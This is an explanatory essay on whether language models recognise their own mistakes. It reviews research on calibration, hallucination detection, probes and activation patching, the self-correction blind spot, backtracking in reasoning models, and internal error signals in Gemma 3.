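# Whether Language Models Have a Concept of a Mistake, and What Correctness Means After Training on Human Feedback

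## What counts as a mistake, and by whose standard

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and answers questions by doing this repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They get things wrong, and when a user objects, they often produce the words "I made a mistake", followed by a different answer. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether some state inside the network marks the error or the network is simply continuing the conversation the way these conversations usually go, having been trained on many texts in which people correct themselves.

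Whether an answer counts as a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. For a language model, that standard could be, for example, the text it learned from, the facts, or the judgment of the people who trained it. Developers finish training a chatbot by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, so the model may end up with a standard of a good answer that differs from truth, or with no standard of its own. Much of the disagreement about whether models "know" when they are wrong comes from using one word for several kinds of error, which are easier to tell apart once we understand how a model arrives at an answer.

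### How a model produces an answer

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the model's stack of layers. Every layer recomputes the lists and mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. The model then assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which the token "be" might get the highest probability. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for each token of the answer.

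Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, urges readers to distinguish a model's learned probabilities from any particular answer drawn from them. This distinction matters when deciding what counts as a mistake. If a model gives a right one-token answer probability 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, the same network will answer correctly about four times in ten under sampling and never under greedy decoding.

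The probabilities depend on the network's weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, a training algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, it takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually comes next and computes the loss, −ln *p*. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total loss over all the tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably.

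Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it further on sample questions paired with good answers. Next, in human feedback training, people compare answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many also add checked-answer rewards, which depend on whether an answer matches an answer key or passes a test suite. Lin points out that these stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of them. After training, the weights stay fixed, so conversations with users do not change them.

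### When the false answer is the better prediction

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and a model gives "Sydney" probability 0.6 and "Canberra", the correct answer, 0.4. If the training text continues with "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If it continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. The measure of error that pretraining minimises can therefore be lower for a false continuation than for a true one.

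Suppose 60 of every 100 such sentences in a corpus end in "Sydney". The model above has an average loss of 0.67 on them. A better-informed model that gave "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 would have an average loss of 2.77, because its loss would be high on each of the 60. Training would push that model back towards the popular error, because the average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in the text.

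Most real texts get Australia's capital right, but truth might also have an advantage in training beyond being more common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size up to 86 million weights. It was below 50% because the false solutions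 were slightly shorter.

This is a single-author preprint on very small models, and Krestnikov could not establish why the correct rule gained some advantage over a false rule of a different construction. Still, the main result fits the Australian case well, because a popular misconception is a consistent falsehood and there is no evident reason why next-token prediction would remove it.

### Four things that people call an error

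The loss measures error only by how poorly the model predicts the training text, whether or not that text is true.

A false statement is an error relative to the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Their main example is birthdays. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from any pattern, so a model that has seen too little about a person can only produce a plausible date. They asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that a base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the statistics of its training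 text. A model that always produced "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

An answer that fails the trainer's standard is an error relative to a grader, whose grades may not match the truth. For example, a test that awards one point for the right birthday and nothing otherwise gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong date, even though "I don't know" makes no false claim about the birthday. Under this rule, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine used this all-or-nothing grading. Human graders can also reject true answers. If the people comparing answers share the misconception about Australia's capital, they will reject "Canberra".

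Someone who means to type "Canberra" but types "Sydney" has made a mistake by her own standard, even if nobody checks the sentence. For a model to make this kind of mistake, it must contain, while it answers, a standard that the answer fails to meet. By contrast, a prediction error is judged against a text, a falsehood against the facts, and a rejected answer by a grader, all of which can be entirely outside the network.

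The training loss shaped the model's weights during pretraining, but the model can't use it as an inner standard when it answers a question. Computing the loss requires the token that actually came next in the training text. A new question has no such token, because whatever the model produces comes next. The model does have its own probabilities and the internal computation behind them, and researchers have looked there for an inner standard.

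### What researchers can measure

The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens. For "Sydney" in the example, it is ln 0.6, or −0.51. The log-probabilities of the tokens in a longer answer add up, so long answers tend to score lower whether or not they are true, and Krestnikov had to check for this effect. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that greedy decoding by definition chooses the answer with the highest probability, so the probabilities give no reason to prefer another answer. They can still be useful for comparing answers to different questions, since an answer with a probability of 0.6 is less certain than one with 0.99.

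A model's confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of the model's answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, without written reasoning, but models that had been through post-training were often overconfident. Even good calibration describes a whole batch of questions, so a perfectly calibrated model can still wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia with 60% confidence, as long as 60% of all the answers it gives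 with that confidence are right.

Sampling several answers to the same question also exposes errors that a model makes inconsistently. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names the right molecular target for the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Their method scores a question by how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. They distinguish these inconsistent errors from those a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. A model that gave "Sydney" probability 0.98 would return it almost every time, so no measure of variation could distinguish that error from knowledge.

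To look beyond a model's output, researchers study its hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and one token position, such as the few thousand numbers at a middle layer for the last token of "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from hidden states. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes that could distinguish right from wrong answers to questions about popular misconceptions, using the hidden states that accompany those answers.

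Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for their method, so a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one about 79% of the time.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some of a model's internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one hidden state from the Eiffel Tower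 run into the Colosseum run shifts the output towards "Paris", that state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model used it.

### Four questions for the evidence

There is a shortcut that would make all this measurement unnecessary. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, the argument goes, so predicting tokens is all it does, and talk of its recognising an error is confused from the start. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does, and it forgets that post-training adds other objectives. The shortcut in the other direction, from fluent apologies to a grasp of error, is no better. The matter has to be settled by studying trained models, and it divides into four questions of rising difficulty:

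1. Can other people call the output wrong?
2. Does some internal state vary with whether the output is wrong?
3. Does the model use that state to revise its answer?
4. Does the model distinguish an answer's seeming right from its being right?

Almost anything that carries information can be wrong by other people's standards, including a stopped clock or a misprinted timetable. Language models plainly can be too, but we can't infer anything from this about what goes on inside them.

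Probes can test whether an internal state varies with wrongness, and the result is a matter of degree. The probes that Cho and colleagues trained reached AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models, well above chance. These scores don't show what the probes detected, since many things besides truth can separate right answers from wrong ones in a given set of questions.

Showing that a model uses an internal signal requires intervening on that signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which strengthening a model's internal confidence signals made it decline to answer less often, and weakening them made it decline more often. So at least some of these signals affect the model's behavior. Revising an answer is harder than declining to give one, though, because a model that changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" has to find the better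 answer as well as hesitate over the first.

The difference between seeming right and being right is the hardest to test for, and the closest to what philosophers have usually meant by having the concept of a mistake. Suppose a model contains a signal that tracks how commonly people assert a claim. People are right about most things they write down often, so the signal would vary with wrongness on most questions, and the model could use it to revise its answers, usually for the better. But if most writers in the corpus named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same signal would lead the model to change "Canberra" back to "Sydney". A person can think that everyone says Sydney, and that she has always felt sure of it herself, and still think it might be wrong. The imagined model has nothing that corresponds to that last thought, and its behaviour on ordinary questions would not reveal this.

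## How models learn to correct themselves from text

People often correct themselves in forum posts, interview transcripts and worked solutions, with a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" followed by a different claim. A network that learns to predict text will learn where such phrases tend to come and what tends to follow them. According to the deflationary hypothesis, a model's self-correction is only this kind of prediction, and the network doesn't have to represent its first answer as false. On this view, the model gives "wait, that's wrong" a high probability when the text so far resembles text in which people backtrack, such as long, hesitant working or an answer that a user has just disputed. It then produces a different answer because a different answer usually comes next.

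Style, topic and length help to predict where a retraction will come, and they are far easier to learn than whether a step of algebra holds. So although people mostly retract things that are wrong, a model that predicts retractions well hasn't necessarily learned to detect errors. A better answer after "wait" doesn't prove detection either, because someone who solves a hard problem twice has two chances to get it right, even if she never notices what was wrong with her first attempt.

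The rival hypothesis is that some internal state varies with whether the answer is wrong and helps cause the retraction. If the deflationary hypothesis is right, how often a model retracts should depend mostly on how many retractions its training text contained and on what the surrounding text looks like, and it should retract right answers about as often as wrong ones that look similar. If models detect errors, retractions should cluster after real errors, a sign of the error should appear inside the network before the retraction does, and the same error should have much the same effect whoever wrote it.

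### Training on errors and retractions

Nobody knows how many retractions an ordinary chatbot's pretraining data contained. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models from scratch on program-generated school maths problems. A typical problem states how the numbers of backpacks in various classrooms depend on one another and asks for one of them. The solution works through the quantities one at a time, in sentences that begin, for example, "Define Film Studio's Backpack as". The program kept the arithmetic trivial, so nearly all the models' mistakes consisted of starting on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on.

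To teach retraction, the program inserted errors into correct solutions. At the start of each sentence, with a fixed probability, it added a wrong quantity followed by a special token that meant "go back", and then the solution continued. Ye and colleagues compared models trained on this text with models trained on the same number of tokens of flawless solutions. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On one set of test problems that needed 23, accuracy was 94% with an insertion probability of one half, compared with 78% with flawless text.

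Models trained on many errors reproduce few of them. With an insertion probability of 0.2, the models retracted fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Decoding accounts for much of this, because four-fifths of the training sentences still went straight to a correct quantity, so a decoding rule that favours probable tokens will seldom start on a wrong one.

The most direct evidence on detection comes from models trained only on flawless solutions. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict, just after a model had named a quantity, whether that quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities. When the model had just named a wrong quantity, the probe flagged the mistake in about 60% of cases. A probe that only reproduced the model's choices would have flagged none. The researchers suggest that the model has many candidates to evaluate before it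 names a quantity, and can then concentrate its computation on the one it named.

These models' training data contained no retractions, so the signal can't be a by-product of learning to write them. This is a real problem for the strongest form of the deflationary hypothesis. But the models did not act on the signal and continued with the bad step. The measurement also does not show whether models trained on retractions rely on the same signal when they retract.

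Ye and colleagues then used software that deleted each step the probe flagged and had the model try again. On the problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 79.6%. A perfect error detector, with up to 50 retries in total per solution, raised it to 90.3%, still below the 94.5% of the model trained on retractions. So that training must have done more than teach the model to notice an error and try again. Perhaps the retracted steps also served as labelled examples of steps not to start on. The training worked nearly as well when the researchers used a random later step of the solution as the "error", even though some of those steps would have been acceptable at that point.

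### Finding an error and fixing it

The word "self-correction" covers both finding an error and producing something better, and the probe experiment separates these two abilities. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had already measured them separately in large commercial models. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked several models to identify the first wrong step, if there was one. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.87% of the time. For four of the five tasks, human annotators with no special expertise had located the errors used to score the models, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

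Fixing errors went better than finding them. When the researchers supplied the true location of the error, PaLM 2 turned between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers into right ones, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was chosen at random. To correct an answer, the software cut the reasoning off just before the bad step and had the model generate that step again, with some randomness, until a different one came up. The model never saw the error or learned that there had been one, and it did better because someone else had found the right place to start over.

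That was in 2023, and models have since improved greatly at mathematics, but locating errors remained a weak point for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. They can do this in easier settings. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted a single error in arithmetic chains and equations and asked a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, for the earliest wrong step. The model sometimes picked the right step and occasionally a later one.

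### The same error in two places

If a model detects an error by its content, it shouldn't matter whether the error appears in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting identical errors in both places. In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies that this is not correct. When the model's own reply begins with the same words, the model stops there without correcting the error.

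Tsui measures a model's blind spot by dividing the share of errors it recovers from in its own reply by the share it recovers from in the user's message, then subtracting the result from one. A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across fourteen open models without special training in reasoning, tested on three sets of problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

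Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's reply and let the model continue. The blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, which is why Tsui calls the ability to self-correct latent. The weights and the error are the same in every condition, so a model that corrects the error in one condition can't be failing in the others for lack of knowledge.

Tsui traces the failure to post-training. In five common collections of sample answers, the median answer contains no correction markers (words such as "wait", "but" and "however"). In two large collections of text by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170, though those texts are much longer. To check that the data were responsible, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, adjusting only a small set of added weights.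 The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. This improvement appeared on mathematical problems, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics.

Ye and colleagues had found that light training of this kind barely helped a model pretrained only on flawless solutions. Pretraining could explain why the two results differ. Llama was pretrained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, including examples of people correcting themselves, so a little training could bring out a pattern it had already learned. Ye's models had not learned that pattern in pretraining.

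These findings fit the deflationary hypothesis fairly well. Whether a model retracts an error depends on how many retractions it trained on and on whether the error is in its own reply or in the user's message. Tsui measured the average difference between the hidden states of two models in these two cases. Shifting the hidden states in the direction of the user-message case made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, while shifts in random directions mostly did nothing. The experiment neither shows nor rules out that the models still detect the error in both places and that the speaker's role only blocks the correction.

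### What "Wait" adds

"Wait" barely moved the hidden states along Tsui's direction, so it must work some other way. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) suggests how it might work. It tested models at successive points in their pretraining by giving them reasoning with planted errors. As pretraining went on, the models became better at reaching the right answer despite the errors, even with no prompt to reconsider. Adding "Wait," made them more likely to say explicitly that something was wrong. When they did, they were about as accurate as when the prompt told them that the reasoning contained a mistake.

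"Wait" may simply be a sign to the model that there is an error, since people seldom write it after a step they are happy with. There was always an error in Tsui's tests, so a model that relied on this sign would have been right every time. Tests on answers that might be right would be more informative.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide it. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solve maths problems 320,000 times, then asked again after adding a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. As shares of the answers at risk, these are almost the same: about 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about 23% of the right answers became wrong. A blind second draw would on average have lost as many right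 answers as it gained, so the cue did help, perhaps by producing more careful working. But it gave no special protection to the answers that were already right, as one would expect if the model could tell them apart from the others.

Another weakness of planted errors as a test of self-correction is that the model didn't make them. A model that would have answered 2 may be given a 3 as its own answer, whereas when it makes a mistake itself, its computation favoured the wrong answer. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that models have the knowledge to catch. For the remaining errors, roughly nine in ten, moving the error to a user's message made no difference, so the large blind spot on planted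 errors is weak evidence of how often chatbots could repair their own answers.

### A formal account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot mathematically. They model an error in the model's own output as a small disturbance to its hidden state and ask whether the disturbance grows or fades as the model produces further tokens. The answer depends on a number ρ, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that carries the disturbance forward. If ρ is below 1, repeated application of the matrix makes the disturbance die away. Their theorem says that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. A second theorem says that a word such as "Wait" triggers self-correction exactly when its relative effect on the hidden state, κ, satisfies

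κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Petrova and Vejsiu's assumptions don't fit the phenomenon. They treat an error in the model's reply as a disturbance to the hidden state and an error in the user's message as text. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are the same text. Petrova and Vejsiu also assume that the hidden state at each token is the hidden state at the previous token plus an update. The usual architecture adds updates from layer to layer at a single token and brings in information from earlier tokens separately.

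The second theorem also has problems. Under the theory, a blind spot exists only when ρ is 1 or more, but in that range the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there and say that a model would first need further training, although Tsui's "Wait" works without any. To recover Tsui's 89.3%, they set ρ to 0.95, a value at which no blind spot exists under their first theorem. Their proof also derives κ *below* the threshold, but the theorem is stated with κ above it.

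Their experiments are not good evidence for the theory. They report a blind spot of 64.5% for ordinary decoding across four models, but the rates they list for the individual models average about 36%. The 64.5% figure is Tsui's average for fourteen models. For now there is no sound mathematical explanation of the blind spot, and Tsui's explanation, based on training data, has much better support.

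### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models frequently retract what they have written without being prompted. Developers train them with rewards for answers that pass a check, or on text from models trained that way, and their reasoning often includes "wait", "hmm" and "let me re-check". In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Yet an ordinary model with "Wait" added often did about as well as its reasoning counterpart. Adding the word raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on the planted errors from 11.7% to 86.8%, compared with 84.3% in the model's reasoning mode. Much of the benefit of the extra training may therefore come from the habit of writing "wait".

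If so, the habit should appear even when nothing is wrong, and it does. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined the working of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They marked each candidate answer a model reached and compared it with the next. More than 90% of the time, the model either repeated its answer or, if it had been right, stayed right. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of these steps. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

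Frequent confirmation of first answers doesn't by itself show that a model checks poorly. If a model gets 80 of 100 first answers right, even a perfect checker would confirm 80 of them. The small gain in accuracy is stronger evidence of poor checking. If the model ended with 83 right answers, checking would have fixed a net three of its 20 errors. Kang and colleagues also found that models re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if signs of error prompted the checking. But their count excludes errors that a model corrected before reaching its first candidate answer, and much useful backtracking could happen there. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) counted reflections anywhere in the working and classified 30% to 40% of them as valid.

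Training on text full of re-checking still helps. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on correct solutions cut off after one, two or up to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longest versions gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference and later corrections for only 0.3. The retractions in Ye's synthetic problems may also have helped by improving first answers.

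d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for something rarer, a change of approach in the middle of the working that a cue such as "wait" announced. They trained small models with checked-answer rewards, used GPT-4o to label over a million pieces of working, and found such changes in 6.31% of them. Across all tasks, the main model was right 2.57% of the time when it changed course and 16.44% when it didn't. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because most of the changes came in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On maths problems the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, those with a change of course were still about 8 percentage points less likely to succeed.

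d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable generation rather than a mechanism for self-correction. As a verdict on whether the changes help, this seems right for the models they studied. But it doesn't follow that the models detect nothing. A model that could find errors and not fix them would also change course mainly in attempts that were going badly, and its accuracy after "wait" would be low for that reason. The trouble is that rambling, unstable working would produce the same pattern with no detection at all. To separate the two, one has to look at what happens inside the network before the word appears.

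Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's written reasoning and recorded the base model's hidden states roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the overall average hidden state from the average at these points to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's hidden states as it wrote made it backtrack much more, but adding it to the base model's hidden states had no such effect.

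So the base model already distinguished the places where a retraction was coming, although it didn't usually retract there. Later training connected this distinction to backtracking. The direction doesn't work by directly raising the probability of words like "wait". This is hard to explain as a purely verbal habit, and it resembles what Ye and colleagues found in models that had never seen a retraction.

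It is unclear what the direction represents. It was present through much of the reasoning model's working, often with no retraction nearby, and some retractions came without it. Ward and colleagues think it may be one of several cues that the model combines, and they studied only this one model. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified a small set of internal features in the same model that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Strengthening or weakening these features led to different kinds of continuation, such as starting again, recalling a fact, expressing doubt and double-checking. A model can double-check or recall a fact when nothing has gone wrong, so a state that reliably comes before "wait" does not necessarily represent an error. Random noise carries no information about whether the answer was wrong, but when Ward and colleagues added it to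 the hidden states, the model still wrote "Wait" more often, though the effect was weaker than that of their direction.

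## Internal signals that an answer is wrong

A retraction in the middle of long reasoning is hard to study because it is often unclear what the model got wrong or what prompted the "wait". Short factual answers, such as a name or a date, are simpler because there is no working to go back over. If a model that has just answered "Sydney" contains some sign that the answer is wrong, it should be close to that word.

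It is not obvious how a model could have an internal signal that its answer is wrong, since greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable answer. The network would have to represent that answer as wrong while giving it the highest probability.

### How a model could reject its own best answer

Probability partly explains why a model can give an answer that it also labels "probably wrong". Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" probability 0.4, "Canberra" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.25. "Sydney" is the most probable answer, but if the model is well calibrated, answers with probability 0.4 are wrong six times in ten. A model that labelled an answer "probably wrong" whenever its probability was below one half would therefore often be right. It would still have no reason to change its answer to "Canberra" or "Melbourne", because both are less probable.

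Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two models of confidence. In a first-order model, a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a second-order model, a partly separate signal evaluates the answer after the choice and can favour a different one. Someone who hits the wrong key and notices at once, without looking at the screen, needs this second kind of signal.

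*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compares the two signals to recall and recognition. A person asked for the capital of Australia may fail to recall Canberra, say "Sydney", and then realise on hearing it that it is wrong. Recall requires producing a name from the question alone, while recognition only requires checking whether a name fits the question. A language model could do both. It produces the first token of its answer from the question alone, but once the answer is part of the text, the hidden states at later tokens can combine information from the question and the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use this combined information.

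### Checking 7,227 trivia answers

The same Google DeepMind study tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer, typically one to three tokens, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed the model the question and its answer, without the confidence rating, and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Y or N as a reply. They then showed it this verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer was. They used greedy decoding throughout, which always picks the most probable next token, so a better second answer couldn't come from random sampling.

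Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. When asked to check its answers, it endorsed 98% of the right ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. Its approval therefore provides little information, since nearly one in five of the answers it endorsed were wrong, compared with about one in four of all its answers. Its rejections were rare but much more informative, since about five in six were of wrong answers.

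The second attempt raised accuracy to 79.2%, a net reduction in errors of about 15%. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had rejected and 27% of those that it had endorsed. About a third of these changes produced a right answer. Some of the gain may come from reasoning itself rather than from noticing errors, since the first prompt forbade any reasoning and the second attempts often included some.

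The researchers then looked for what predicted Gemma's verdicts. Stated confidence and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted about equally well whether an answer was right, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Among the wrong answers, however, stated confidence distinguished the errors Gemma would reject from those it would endorse (AUROC 0.737), while log-probability did not (0.481). An appendix gives slightly different values, 0.703 and 0.530, which lead to the same conclusion. If Gemma had simply rejected any answer with a low probability, log-probability would have predicted its verdicts well.

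A probe trained on the hidden state at the newline after the answer, at layer 30 of the model's 62, did better than either. Each token's computation can draw only on the text before it, so this state can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to verify. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958, so the verdict was largely settled before the model was asked for one.

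The 0.958 figure measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, not how well it detects errors, and the model missed two-thirds of its errors. Across all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. When Gemma was about to endorse a false answer, the probe could usually predict that endorsement at the newline too.

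The researchers also tried to predict which corrections would succeed. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and its stated confidence, log-probabilities and verdicts together did not predict which changes would produce a right answer (AUROC 0.475). The probe reached 0.614. The paper concludes that the internal signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error, but 0.614 is weak support for such a strong claim, since guessing would score 0.5. The probe reached 0.679 on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It reached 0.862 when Gemma had to label the logical relation between two sentences, but that task has only three labels, so a model that gives up one has two left to choose from.

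### Is it only the difficulty of the question?

An internal state that tracked only a question's difficulty would also correlate with wrong answers, since models make more errors on hard questions. To test whether the answer itself mattered, the researchers took 1,929 of the questions and replaced Gemma's answers with false ones that GPT-4o had invented. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated field. The questions were the same each time, so difficulty can't explain the differences.

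On these questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own errors. Those errors all come from questions that it got wrong, whereas the invented answers covered every question, including the many that it could answer. Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra will easily reject "Sydney", no matter who suggested it. The 59% therefore doesn't by itself show that Gemma is lenient towards its own work, as in the blind spot that Tsui measured.

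The researchers also controlled for difficulty by sampling 20 answers to each question and using the share of right ones to measure how reliably the model could answer it. The newline state still improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer, and whether the second answer would be right, after this adjustment. They also report that the direction in the hidden states that predicts the verdict is almost exactly perpendicular to the one that predicts this reliability. This is weaker evidence that the two signals are separate than it sounds, because scores along perpendicular directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional hidden states can still be correlated.

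### Whether the model uses the signal

To find out whether the state at the newline affects the verdict, the researchers intervened on it in 1,000 of the trivia questions. They measured error detection by

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is zero. It was 1.17 before any intervention.

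They first corrupted the answer by replacing the input for each of its tokens with an average over other questions. The model could no longer read which answer it was supposed to check, and d′ fell to 0.09. Then, keeping the corruption in place, they restored the newline's hidden state at a single layer to its value in the normal run. Restoring it at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of what the corruption had removed. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect at any layer, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that state.

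In the reverse test, however, leaving the answer intact and replacing only the newline state with an average barely changed d′ at any layer. Replacing the state at the answer's last token instead eliminated error detection in the early and middle layers. Replacing both lowered d′ further around layer 27, to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when only the answer's last token was replaced. The newline state therefore contributes to error detection when the signal from the answer's last token is missing.

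The newline state is largely sufficient for error detection but not necessary. The restoration shows that the newline carries information the model can use to reach a verdict. The averaging shows that the same information is available elsewhere, so it is unknown how much an ordinary verdict depends on the newline.

The restored newline state could hold a finished evaluation of the answer, or it could hold a copy of the answer itself, which later layers then evaluate. In a companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this for confidence ratings. They copied the newline state from a question that Gemma had answered with low confidence into a run on another question that it had answered with high confidence. The rating fell, and it rose when they copied a state the other way. If the state contained only an answer, copying it should have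 disrupted the rating in no particular direction. The shifts were also larger than the disruption when both questions had the same level of confidence. The newline state must therefore carry something like a level of confidence that keeps its meaning when it is moved to a different question.

### How the signal arises

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks for it. They steered the model by strengthening or weakening the direction in its hidden states that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers. In their prompt, the request for a rating came after the answer, so the hidden state at the newline following the answer could not reflect the request. Steering that state still moved the rating up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35.

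This order suggests that the model gathers information about the answer at the newline and passes it on when it has to give a rating. To test this, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a token's computation draw on earlier tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking the last token's attention to the newline changed about 21%, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the last token's direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition.

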